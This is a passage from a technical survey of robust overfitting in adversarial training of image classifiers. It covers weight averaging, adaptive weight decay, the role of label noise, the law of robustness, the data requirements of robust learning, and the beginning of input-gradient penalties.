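By 2021, three research groups had reported that augmentation beyond the usual random cropping did not help adversarial training. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, showed that it does help if the final network uses an average of the weights over many training steps. After each step, the trainer updates a second set of weights θ′, which takes no part in training:

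$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

With τ = 0.999, the weights from 1,000 steps ago (about ten passes through the data in these experiments) count 37% as much as the current ones, and those from 5,000 steps ago less than 1%. The good weights from before the overfitting began therefore end up with almost no influence on the average. Averaging raised robust accuracy (100% minus robust error) even with ordinary cropping, but after the learning rate was cut, the averaged network slowly got worse too.

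Rebuffi and colleagues explain the benefit of averaging by comparing it to an ensemble. Weights from different points in training may give the same overall accuracy but misclassify different examples, and averaging cancels some of these mistakes. The members of Goodfellow and colleagues' ensemble shared the same weakness, but these networks have already undergone adversarial training, so their remaining mistakes vary more. However, the average can only be good if the weights in it are still good, and robust overfitting makes the later ones worse.

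This explains why augmentation seemed useless without weight averaging. Mixup prevents the late decline but lowers the peak, so it looks worse than cropping when only the best checkpoints are compared. Averaging the weights makes the long stretch of steady performance an advantage. CutMix, which replaces part of one image with part of another, also prevented the decline, and its peak was about as high as that of cropping. With averaging, CutMix raised robust accuracy by 3.06 points over cropping, while mixup raised it by only 0.91 points. Cutout, which still allowed robust overfitting, gained less from averaging than CutMix did.

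In 2021, a CIFAR-10 model trained with CutMix and weight averaging reached 60.07% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 under a strong set of attacks, 2.93 points above the previous best for a model trained without extra data. Training also used other regularisers, including weight decay and the TRADES loss, so augmentation explains the improvement but not the full 60.07%.

### Weight decay that follows the gradient

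In *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022) faced the same dilemma as Rice and colleagues when they varied the strength of weight decay. Even the best fixed strength they found, λ = 0.00089, left some overfitting.

They blamed the changing balance between the loss gradient's pull on the weights and that of weight decay. Their CIFAR-10 network ended with weights of length 35.6, and at that length λ = 0.00089 gives weight decay a pull of about 0.03. That is 3% of the loss gradient when the gradient has length 1, but 30% when it has length 0.1. A single λ can therefore be too weak at one point in training and too strong at another.

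Adaptive weight decay keeps the ratio constant by recomputing λ at every step:

$$\lambda_t = \lambda_{\text{awd}}\,\frac{\|\nabla_w L\|_2}{\|w\|_2}$$

With λ_awd = 0.022, the weight decay term that shrinks the weights towards zero is always about 2.2% as large as the loss gradient. The decay therefore strengthens if the gradient becomes large late in training because some examples are hard to fit, and weakens when the gradient is small. This adjustment takes almost no extra computation, since training already requires the gradient.

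On CIFAR-10, replacing the best fixed penalty with the adaptive one raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.19% to 50.03% and accuracy on clean images from 84.31% to 87.08%. Both networks used early stopping, so the adaptive penalty did more than prevent the late decline. Robust accuracy also improved by 0.5 to 6.9 points on the five other datasets tested. Part of the CIFAR-10 gain may come from a weak baseline, because plain adversarial training reached 48.46% on a slightly deeper network in another comparison in the same paper.

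The adaptive penalty left the CIFAR-10 network with a weight norm of 7.1 instead of 35.6, and Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that the smaller weights may help it generalise. Their size alone probably explains little, because a wide residual network rescales the outputs of most layers to a standard size, which cancels most changes in the scale of the weights. But the same size of training step turns a short weight vector further than a long one, so weight decay in such a network also affects how fast the weights change direction. In a linear classifier, a penalty instead changes the balance between examples.

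### Perturbing the weights as well as the input

Wu, Xia and Wang proposed in 2020 to attack the weights during adversarial training too. At each step, the trainer first finds the worst change δ to each input, then a small change v to the weights that raises the loss on those attacked inputs:

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{\|v\|\le\rho\|w\|}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(w+v,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

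The trainer computes the gradient at w + v but applies the step to w. This favours flat solutions, where the loss stays low when the weights change a little. The idea is that a sharp solution fits the training examples too closely, and a slightly different set of examples would produce a much higher loss. Some researchers explain the benefit of weight averaging the same way, because averaged weights tend to lie in flatter regions.

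In figures collected by Ghiasi and colleagues, weight perturbation reached 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 48.46% for plain adversarial training. On CIFAR-100 the gain was only 0.4 points. They also combined their method with ASAM, an optimiser that perturbs the weights in a similar way. The CIFAR-100 results depend heavily on the strength of weight decay.

| Weight decay | Optimiser | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
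|---|---|---|
| Fixed, λ = 0.0005 | Ordinary | 22.53% |
| Fixed, λ = 0.0005 | ASAM | 22.55% |
| Fixed, λ = 0.00281 | ASAM | 26.38% |
| Adaptive | Ordinary | 27.15% |
| Adaptive | ASAM | 29.54% |

ASAM brought no improvement at the original penalty strength. Retuning the fixed penalty then added almost four points, more than half of the total improvement. A comparison that tunes one regulariser and leaves the others at their usual values can therefore miss most of the improvement from combining them. The last result is close to the 29.80% that Rebuffi and colleagues got on an equally large network with CutMix and averaged weights.

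None of these methods has solved the problem. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes robust overfitting as a central failure of adversarial training that early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve.

### Wrong labels

One explanation for robust overfitting is that networks eventually memorise training examples with wrong labels. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) proved in *How benign is benign overfitting?* that such memorisation can destroy robustness even when standard error stays low. Suppose the inputs lie in finitely many balls of radius ρ, each containing only one true class. If the training set is large enough, every ball contains at least one mislabelled example. A classifier that fits all the training labels gives the wrong answer at that example, which is at most 2ρ away from every other point in the ball. An attacker who can move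 inputs by up to 2ρ can therefore fool the classifier on every input.

For example, if there are ten equally likely balls and a 1% chance that a label is wrong, then by the theorem's formula about 6,900 training examples are enough for this to happen with 99% probability. The result holds for any classifier that interpolates, because it depends only on where the mislabelled examples are.

The proof does not carry over directly to photographs. At ε = 8/255 the balls could have a radius of at most 4/255, and two photographs of different objects almost always differ by more than that in some pixel. Nearly every image would therefore need its own ball, but the theorem requires many more training examples than balls. Sanyal and colleagues note that real classifiers are much more vulnerable than memorised label noise alone would make them. A wrong label could still reduce robustness farther away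 by distorting the decision boundary, as in Tanay and Griffin's account of tilting, but the theorem does not cover that case.

Their experiments show how early stopping could help. They trained a network on noisy copies of two MNIST digits, with some labels flipped. After 20 steps it fitted the correctly labelled examples but not the mislabelled ones, and few attacks succeeded. By step 160 it had fitted the wrong labels as well, and many more attacks succeeded. In the network's internal representation, most of the successful adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled examples of the other class.

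This network had ordinary training, whereas robust overfitting occurs in adversarial training, which resists wrong labels to some extent. When Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images, ordinary training fitted every label. Adversarial training left 997 training images misclassified, 994 of which had random labels. But about 8,100 of the 9,000 randomly labelled images would have received a wrong label, so the adversarially trained network must have fitted roughly seven out of eight of the wrong labels. Memorised noise is therefore still a plausible cause of robust overfitting.

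Adversarial training also tends to fail to fit rare but correctly labelled examples, such as an unusual kind of cat. Sanyal and colleagues argue that it cannot distinguish these from mislabelled ones. Not fitting them lowers accuracy on similar test images, which may partly explain why adversarially trained networks have higher error on unperturbed images.

A later paper, *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022), gave a stronger version of the theorem and reported that the labelling mistakes people naturally make seem to harm robustness less than uniformly random ones. Experiments with random labels may therefore exaggerate how much the mistakes in real datasets harm robustness.

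### Overfitting without any noise

Wrong labels cannot be the only cause, because robust overfitting also occurs when every label is correct. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* for linear models with Gaussian inputs, as the number of features (d) and the number of examples (n) grow in proportion.

The simplest case is regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. The true answer is w\*·x for a weight vector w\* of length 1. The attacker may only make ℓ2 changes at right angles to w\*, so no attack alters the true answer. Let a be the model's error along w\*, and let b be the length of its weights at right angles to w\*. If e is the prediction error without an attack, the attacker can increase its absolute value by εb. The average squared error under attack is then

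$$\mathbb{E}\big(|e|+\varepsilon b\big)^2 = a^2+(1+\varepsilon^2)\,b^2+\varepsilon\sqrt{8/\pi}\;b\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$$

Without an attack, this is a² + b², and both kinds of error count equally. Under attack, b counts for more. A ridge penalty shrinks all the weights, which lowers b but raises a.

With twice as many inputs as examples and ε = 0.4, the solution that fits the data exactly has a² = b² = 0.25. Its standard error is 0.50 and its robust error is 0.77, both measured as average squared error. A ridge penalty of λ = 0.2 changes a² to 0.33 and b² to 0.19. This raises the standard error to 0.52 but lowers the robust error to 0.75, even though there is no noise for the penalty to suppress.

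The benefit in this example is small, and where it is larger, it may only reflect how poor the exact fit is. With eight times as many inputs as examples, the exact fit has a robust error of 1.09, which is worse than the error of 1 from a model that always predicts zero, so almost any shrinkage looks like an improvement.

Classification is a better test, because shrinking all the weights equally does not change any predicted label. Donhauser and colleagues studied adversarial training of logistic regression under ℓ∞ attacks, with a true label that depends on a single input feature. Without a penalty, gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin classifier that Feng and Paudice analysed. Both a ridge penalty and early stopping gave lower robust error than that classifier. The ridge penalty's benefit follows from formulas they derived, but the evidence for early stopping comes from simulations.

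They also ruled out wrong labels as the cause of the overfitting. In ordinary adversarial training, some attacked examples cross the true boundary but keep their original label, which is then wrong. With ε = 0.1, this happened to about 8% of the examples. When the researchers allowed only attacks that do not cross the boundary, the classifier overfitted just as before.

Donhauser and colleagues conjecture that the explanation lies in the examples with the smallest margins, and simulations support this. With a weak penalty, training maximises the smallest margin. In high dimensions the examples are nearly at right angles, so raising every margin requires spreading weight across many inputs. This increases the ℓ1 norm of the weights, which an ℓ∞ attacker exploits. With a stronger penalty, training maximises the average margin instead, as in Tanay and Griffin's account of weight decay. A classifier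 can have a high average margin while concentrating its weight on the one input that matters.

Flipping enough training labels that no linear classifier could fit them all lowered robust error for the classifier trained without a penalty. The wrong labels helped because the model could not fit them all, which kept training from reaching the harmful limit. In Sanyal and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, the harm comes from fitting wrong labels. A well-chosen ridge penalty still did better, so there is no reason to add wrong labels on purpose.

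These results concern particular interpolating solutions, which fit the data exactly. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) points out that the results leave open whether other interpolating solutions would be more robust.

### Too few examples

A third explanation is statistical error, the difference between the training set and the distribution it was drawn from. The attacker in adversarial training moves the training examples but cannot change how common each kind of example is, so the network can still rely on chance patterns in the sample. In *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) let the attacker move the examples within a Wasserstein distance and then change their weights in the training loss, up to a limit γ on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how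 much two distributions differ.

At the default of γ = 0.1, the attacker can make the hardest tenth of the examples account for about 28% of the loss instead of 10%. Further reducing the loss on easy examples then lowers the overall loss by less.

On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, the method raised final robust accuracy from 45.16% in plain adversarial training to 48.58%, but lowered the best robust accuracy reached during training from 52.91% to 51.95%. The gap between best and final accuracy shrank from 7.75 points to 3.36. The method therefore reduces the harm from training too long, but plain adversarial training with early stopping gives a slightly more robust network.

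Liu and colleagues also proved that, with high probability, the loss under attack on new data is no higher than their training loss. The guarantee requires enough examples to cover the space of possible inputs with small balls. With 50,000 images and γ = 0.1, the formula gives a useful probability only if fewer than about 3,600 balls can cover the space. They cite an estimate that CIFAR-10 images vary along about 26 independent directions. Even splitting each direction in half would give 67 million regions, so the proof gives no useful guarantee for CIFAR-10, and the support for the method on that dataset comes from the experiments.

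Their success is hard to reconcile with the idea that wrong labels are the main cause of the overfitting. Mislabelled examples tend to have a high loss, so an attacker who adds weight to the hardest examples should make the network more likely to memorise them, yet the overfitting shrank.

### Features that several classes share

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, looked instead at which features the network stops using. Some features indicate more than one class. Wheels, for instance, suggest a car or a truck, which helps to rule out the other eight CIFAR-10 classes. Wei and colleagues argue that such features are useful for robust classification.

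Training on standard labels discourages the use of features that classes share. If the label gives the car class a probability of 1, any evidence that also raises the score for trucks adds to the loss. Early in training, this addition is small compared with the benefit of using the shared features. Once the loss on attacked training images is low, the easiest way to reduce it further is to rely on features that only one class has. The network then has less evidence for classifying a new image that an attacker has disturbed.

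To measure how much classes share features, Wei and colleagues broke each class score down into the contributions of the features in the network's last layer. They averaged these contributions over attacked test images of each class and compared the averages between classes. The overlap grew until the network reached its best robust accuracy, at epoch 108 of 200, then shrank considerably by the end of training. Training with smaller perturbation budgets reduced both robust overfitting and the loss of overlap.

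The account would also explain why soft labels help. In knowledge distillation, the predicted probabilities of a second network, the teacher, replace part of the standard label. An image of a car might then be labelled partly as a truck, so the network being trained can keep using wheels as a feature. Wei and colleagues cite an improvement in robust accuracy from 41% to 48% on CIFAR-10. In their own experiment, the overlap hardly changed between the best and the last checkpoint.

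The evidence is mostly correlational. A network that has begun to memorise individual images would probably also rely less on shared features, so the lost overlap could be a symptom of overfitting rather than its cause. The explanation also cannot cover the linear case of Donhauser and colleagues, because it has only two classes and so no feature can help rule out a third. Robust overfitting may well have several causes, whose relative importance differs between datasets.

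### The sudden collapse of single-step training

Adversarial training takes much less computation with a one-step attack than with PGD, but it can fail more drastically. Within a few passes over the training data, the network may lose all its robustness to multi-step attacks while remaining accurate under the one-step attack used in training. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. Rice and colleagues explain that a stronger attack on the training images reveals it immediately. Robust overfitting, in contrast, appears only on test images and under the same attack as in training. One-step training can also lead to robust overfitting without catastrophic overfitting.

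*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. In their account, the one-step changes come to contain a pattern that reveals the true class, and the network learns to rely on that pattern instead of resisting the change. When they added a term to the training loss that discouraged such shared patterns, the collapse did not occur.

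An ℓ2 penalty did not prevent the collapse in their experiments. Networks trained with it still lost their robustness in the later stages. Zhao and colleagues noticed that collapsed networks contain a few weights far larger than the average in their layer, and designed a penalty for these outliers. If r is a weight's distance from the layer's mean absolute weight, divided by that mean, its penalty is proportional to

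$$r\,e^{\,r-10}$$

This is about 0.0001 for r = 1, 10 for r = 10 and over 2,000 for r = 15. An ℓ2 penalty grows much more slowly, so making it strong enough to remove the outliers would also shrink all the ordinary weights. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the end of training with ε = 16/255, twice the usual budget.

| Training | Clean images | One-step attack | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
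|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 80.80% | 76.62% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| One-step with outlier penalty | 74.84% | 46.81% | 36.21% | 15.70% |

The first row is also an extreme case of gradient masking. With the outlier penalty, training remained stable in all three runs. Clipping the large weights helped for a while, but training was unstable and could collapse again at any time. The outlier penalty's threshold also needs tuning. If it is too low, the penalty restricts ordinary weights and harms the whole network, and if it is too high, the outliers return.

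## How much model size and data robustness requires

Regularisation is traditionally said to work by limiting capacity, the range of functions that training can choose from. A model with less capacity can fit less noise, so its training error is a better guide to its error on new data. Limiting capacity in this way probably does not help robustness. Rice and colleagues found that a network twice as wide was more robust, and a family of theorems known as the law of robustness offers a possible reason. According to these theorems, a model that fits noisy labels must be steeper if it has fewer parameters.

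### The law of robustness

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, conjectured that any two-layer network with m neurons that fits n noisy labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of

$$\sqrt{n/m}$$

The analysis uses ℓ2 distances and assumes that inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, with random labels of +1 or −1.

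For n = 50,000, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, the lower bound on the slope is 10 with 500 neurons and 1 with 50,000 neurons, ignoring constants and logarithms. A slope of 10 can take the output from 1 to −1 over a distance of 0.2. A slope of 1 is no steeper than necessary, because two points on the sphere are at most 2 apart, so any function that fits both labels must have a slope of at least 1 somewhere.

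Merely memorising the labels takes far fewer neurons, about n/d. For images with 3,072 values, that is about 16 neurons, and the bound on the slope is √d, or about 55. With one neuron per example, a smooth fit is easy to construct: neuron i outputs 10 max(0, xᵢ·x − 0.9), which equals 1 at training example xᵢ and 0 outside a small cap around it. In high dimensions the caps do not overlap, so the slope never exceeds 10. When Bubeck and colleagues trained networks with n neurons, the largest gradient they measured stayed roughly constant as d grew, but with 10n/d neurons it grew in proportion to √d.

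Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a version for almost any model with p parameters, including deep networks:

$$\text{Lipschitz constant} \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

The lower bound on the Lipschitz constant L comes from counting functions. On a sphere of high dimension d, a function with small L is close to its average value at almost every point, a property called isoperimetry. The chance that one fixed function fits n random labels is therefore at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions. For one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the labels, p must be at least nd/L², so L must be at least √(nd/p). A two-layer network with m neurons has about md parameters, which gives √(n/m) again.

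The count is finite only if the parameters have limited size, since a single number with unlimited digits could store an entire dataset. Bubeck and Sellke used this idea to build a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter, which selects a function from an enormous list. In 100 dimensions, the network can fit at least three quarters of about 10²⁸ random labels with a Lipschitz constant on the order of 1,000, while the formula would require a constant of about 10¹⁵. *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) had already settled the original conjecture for two-layer networks with bounded weights, but the unbounded case remained open.

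### Why large weights do not help a two-layer network

*A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, July 2026) proves the conjecture for weights of any size, up to one logarithmic factor. The proof covers every piecewise-linear activation function, including ReLU. The logarithmic factor matters at realistic sizes. With 50,000 examples, 500 neurons and 3,072 dimensions, it is about 25, which lowers the bound from 10 to 2, ignoring constants.

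The key step concerns the kinks in the network's output. Each ReLU unit bends the output along a hyperplane, where the unit switches on. Shmalo first merges units that share a hyperplane, so that coefficients of 1,000,000 and −1,000,000 cancel. Now take a point on one hyperplane that lies on none of the others. Near this point every other unit is linear, so crossing the hyperplane changes the slope from some value β to β + α, where α is the coefficient of the kink. If the function has Lipschitz constant L, both slopes lie between −L and L, and therefore

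$$|\alpha| \le 2L$$

A smooth function cannot contain a large kink, even if the network's weights are large. (On the sphere, the bound on a kink's size has an extra factor that depends on the kink's position.) Any smooth network of this kind can therefore be rewritten with bounded weights, which lets Shmalo count functions much as Bubeck and Sellke did.

The argument fails for smooth activation functions. Two units with coefficients of 1,000 and −1,000 and slightly different biases can nearly cancel, and the resulting smooth function has no kinks from which to infer the large coefficients. The conjecture is still open for such activations at most widths.

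Shmalo's proof also shows that the number of distinct kinks matters more than the number of neurons. A network with 50,000 units whose kinks lie on only 500 hyperplanes has the same bound as a network with 500 units. Gradient descent can make units redundant in this way, as in the feature averaging that Li and colleagues analysed. A wide network may therefore have the effective capacity of a much narrower one.

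### Removing parameters and leaving noise unfitted

A regulariser can remove parameters or stop the model from fitting noise. The law separates these two effects, which the traditional view treats as one.

Removing parameters raises the lower bound if the model still fits the noise. Bubeck and Sellke proved that when only s of the weights are non-zero, s replaces p in the formula, up to a logarithmic factor. An ℓ1 penalty that set 99% of a network's weights to zero would therefore make the bound ten times larger. In a linear classifier, by contrast, the same kind of penalty improves robustness to ℓ∞ attacks. The bound also applies to a small network distilled from a large one.

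Leaving noise unfitted lowers the bound. Let σ² be the noise level, the mean squared error that remains even for the best possible predictor, and let the model's training error be σ² − g. Bubeck and Sellke's full bound is then of the order of

$$\frac{g}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

With purely random labels of ±1, σ² is 1. A model that always outputs 0 has a training error of 1 and a slope of 0, and the law does not restrict it. For a model that reaches an error of 0.5, the lower bound on the slope is half that for a model that fits every label. If only 1% of otherwise predictable labels are flipped, σ is about 0.2, and the bound even for a perfect fit is only a fifth of the bound for random labels, so a bound of 10 would fall to 2.

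Weight decay and early stopping can therefore help by leaving some noise unfitted, without making the model smaller. Bubeck and Sellke point out that the law's conclusion does not apply if training stops at the noise level, and they see the success of early stopping in adversarial training as support for the law. The law cannot be the whole explanation, because Donhauser and colleagues found robust overfitting without any noise. The law does not apply in that case, since a small model might already be able to represent a smooth function that is perfectly accurate.

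*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects the law to performance on new data. If a model has Lipschitz constant L and mean squared training error R, an attack of size ρ can raise that error to at most (√R + Lρ)². The model's robust test error cannot fall below σ², the error due to noise that no model could predict. With σ² = 0.25, R = 0.01 and Lρ = 0.2, the robust training error is at most 0.09, so the robust test error is at least 0.16 higher. Making the function smoother lowers L and widens this guaranteed gap. However, because the gap comes from unpredictable noise, the theorem does not show that attacks do extra damage on new inputs.

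### What a Lipschitz bound leaves out

Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data even when its average squared gradient is exponentially small, so a function with a large Lipschitz constant need not be steep near typical inputs. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) proved that, under moderate attacks, adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy labels and still have nearly the lowest possible robust error. This does not contradict Sanyal and colleagues' theorem on memorised labels, which applies only if most inputs have a mislabelled example within the attacker's reach.

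The law also depends on how the inputs are distributed. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) found that for general distributions, on the order of n parameters, rather than nd, may be enough for a smooth fit. More and colleagues report that the corresponding lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is of order n^(1/d). For 50,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, so the bound rules out almost nothing.

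Bubeck and Sellke compared their formula with real networks. On MNIST, the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' networks jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. The formula gives 1 to 10 million parameters if the images vary along 15 to 150 independent directions. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimated 10 to 100 billion parameters, at least ten times as many as the robustly trained networks of 2021 had. They call the comparison highly speculative. The experiments measured test accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, while the theorem concerns fit to the training data and slopes measured in ℓ2.

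Even where the law permits a smooth fit, training may not find one. Shmalo trained ReLU networks on 192 randomly labelled points in 24 dimensions, penalising an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, until the mean squared error was below 0.5.

| Neurons | √(n/m) | Measured Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2.83 | 5.52 |
| 96 | 1.41 | 4.88 |
| 384 | 0.71 | 4.75 |

Using sixteen times as many neurons reduced √(n/m) by 75% but the measured constant by only 14%. Shmalo did not run the optimisation to its minimum, so smoother fits may exist. It is not known whether two-layer networks can come close to √(n/m) when m is much smaller than n.

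The networks that Vardi and colleagues studied were fragile at every width they tried, although a robust network of the same kind existed. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) gives a related explanation. Training only to minimise error on clean data favours simple, easy-to-fit features, and the network may not learn robust features if they are more complex. A larger model can represent more robust solutions, but something else, such as a penalty, the optimiser or adversarial training, has to lead training to one of them.

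### Robust learning can need more examples

Even a large enough model can lack the information it needs to be robust. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) showed this for two classes of Gaussian data in d dimensions, with centres θ and −θ. The vector θ has length √d, so a typical coordinate has size 1, while the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of order d^(1/4).

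One training example is enough to classify new inputs with at most 1% error. The learner uses the example as the weight vector, with its sign reversed if the label is negative. On a new input, the d coordinates of the signal add up to a score of about d. The noise terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so they rarely change the predicted label if the constant in the noise level is small enough.

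An ℓ∞ attacker prevents this cancellation. He can lower the score by ε‖w‖₁, and the noise in the weights makes this about εd·d^(1/4), which exceeds the signal once ε is larger than the order of d^(−1/4). Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n. For the signal to win, the learner needs

$$n \;\approx\; \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

examples, up to a constant. Doubling the attacker's budget quadruples the requirement. With 3,072 dimensions, one example is enough for budgets up to about 0.03, while a budget of 0.25 takes about 55 times as many.

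Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning algorithm can do much better, whatever its regulariser or model size. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, the expected robust error is almost 50%, which is no better than giving the same answer to every input. The proof uses only one fixed perturbation per class, so the attacker does not need to know the classifier.

### Why robust fits to CIFAR-10 do not generalise

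Schmidt and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified almost all training images correctly under attack but had only 47% robust accuracy on test images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) investigates this gap using 1-Lipschitz networks, in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. This makes it possible to prove from the output scores that certain predictions withstand any ℓ2 change to the input up to a given size. Certified robust accuracy is the share of inputs classified correctly with this guarantee, and it is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy.

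A fully connected network had enough capacity to be robust on its training images. After 3,000 passes through the data without augmentation, its certified accuracy on those images was almost perfect even for changes of size 1, about seven times the usual budget of 36/255. On test images, it did much worse at every budget. Prach and Lampert built an architecture that reached 93.2% ordinary accuracy with one loss function and 61.7% certified accuracy with another, but never both at once, which suggests that the architecture was not the problem either.

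Each doubling of the training set added about five points of certified accuracy, with computation held constant. More computation on the same data helped much less.

To find out what robust training lacks, Prach and Lampert split the images into 3,072 principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They kept only some of these components and trained an ordinary network and a 1-Lipschitz network on the result.

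| Directions kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, test accuracy | 1-Lipschitz network, certified test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 largest | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 512 largest | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 16 largest and 2,560 smallest | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |

The 2,560 lowest-variance directions contain only 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network trained on them alone had 85% test accuracy. These directions carry real information about the class, but a small change to the image can overwrite it. In Tanay and Griffin's experiments, the decision boundary tilted along such directions to fit noise. On CIFAR-10, relying on them also improves accuracy on clean images, so training encourages this even when every label is correct.

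A regulariser that suppresses the small directions would stop a network from relying on them, but the table suggests that it would not close the gap. The 1-Lipschitz network had almost the same certified accuracy with and without those directions. It had too few examples to learn how the larger directions determine the class.

Even with more data, a larger model may still be necessary. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) proved that about Nd parameters are enough to fit N training examples of dimension d robustly, but that low robust error on new inputs can require a network whose size is exponential in the number of independent directions in the data. In such cases no regulariser can make a smaller network robust, because the network cannot represent the robust classifier.

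### When adversarial training raises robust error

With very few examples, training against the attack can give lower robust accuracy than ignoring it. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) proves this for linear classifiers when the attacker targets the part of the input that determines the class. In the proof, the first coordinate is r/2 for positive examples and −r/2 for negative ones, and the other d − 1 coordinates are Gaussian noise. The attacker can change only the first, by less than r/2.

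If there are fewer examples than noise coordinates, a classifier can fit the labels using noise alone. Ordinary gradient descent uses both the noise and the first coordinate, which it weights in proportion to r/2. Adversarial training with budget ε moves every training example towards the boundary, so the first coordinate's weight becomes proportional to r/2 − ε. The classifier then relies more on noise, which doesn't help it classify new inputs.

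For example, let r = 12, d = 1,000 and ε = 4.5, with 50 training examples and a noise standard deviation of 1. At the middle of the range the theorem allows, the robust error is about 2% after ordinary training and 31% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained classifier gains some robustness by being less sensitive to the attack, but it loses much more by using the wrong coordinates.

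The theorem also covers small ℓ1 attacks, but not ℓ∞ attacks. In a small ℓ1 attack, the attacker's best strategy is to concentrate the perturbation on the first coordinate. An ℓ∞ attack does more damage to a classifier that spreads its weight over many noise coordinates.

Clarysse and colleagues found the same effect in deep networks. On a dataset of water birds and land birds, where the attack darkened or brightened the bird, adversarial training raised robust error with fewer than about 200 training images and lowered it with more. When the attack was motion blur, adversarial training hurt with 20 images and helped with 50. Results were similar on small subsets of CIFAR-10 when the attacker could black out a 2-by-2-pixel square. Searching more exactly for the worst square during training made the final network less robust.

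Adversarial training did worse than ordinary training even with standard regularisation. The researchers had tuned weight decay on held-out data in every experiment, and the result held when they added early stopping.

### Knowledge that can replace data

Prach and Lampert constructed a problem that shows how much data a learner can need when it has no prior knowledge of the task. For 50,000 training examples, each input has 23 coordinates. The first 22 are random values of +1 or −1, and a table with about 4.2 million entries assigns a label to each combination. The last coordinate is a tiny number with the same sign as the label.

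A classifier that uses only the last coordinate is always right until an attacker sets that coordinate to zero. A robust classifier exists, because the attacker cannot flip the large coordinates, but it needs the table. The training set covers at most 1.2% of the table's entries, and a learning algorithm can do no better than chance on the rest. On average over all possible tables, no learning algorithm achieves more than 50.6% robust accuracy.

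A regulariser can help if the table follows a pattern it favours. Suppose the label always equals one of the 22 large coordinates. A learner that considers only rules of this form can identify the right coordinate from ten examples with about 98% probability, and the resulting classifier is robust. It needs ten examples rather than millions because its assumption about the task is correct. A preference for small weights or few parameters would have the same effect only if it happened to favour the same rule.

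Schmidt and colleagues give a case where such an assumption is realistic. In their second model, every pixel is +1 or −1 and agrees with its class's pattern slightly more often than not. One example is again enough for standard accuracy, while a linear classifier needs many more to be robust to ℓ∞ attacks. But if the classifier first rounds every pixel to +1 or −1, it undoes any change smaller than 1, and one example is enough for robustness too. MNIST digits are almost black and white, and adding a rounding step to an ordinary network made it nearly as robust as the best published models at ε = 0.1, with no other change to training. Photographs contain many intermediate values, so rounding them would destroy much of the information the classifier needs.

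## Penalties on how the output responds to the input

Weight penalties act on a network's parameters, but an attacker can exploit only the function that those parameters compute. Suppose two hidden units have the same input weights and bias, and output weights of 10 and −10. Their contributions cancel for every input, so the pair has no effect on the output, yet weight decay penalises it heavily. Conversely, layers with modest weights can combine to make a deep network very sensitive to its input. The spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector, measured in ℓ2. Thirty layers, each with a spectral norm of 1.2, can stretch a change to the input by a factor of up to 1.2³⁰, or about 237.

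Researchers have therefore designed penalties on the function itself, which measure how strongly the output responds to a change in the input. Most start from an approximation to the worst-case loss.

### The first-order rule

For a small change δ, the loss L at the attacked input is roughly its original value plus a linear term, ∇ₓL(x)·δ. This term has the same form as the change in a linear classifier's score, with the gradient in place of the weights. Its largest value under a budget of ε is therefore ε times the dual norm of the gradient:

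$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta)\;\approx\; L(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_*$$

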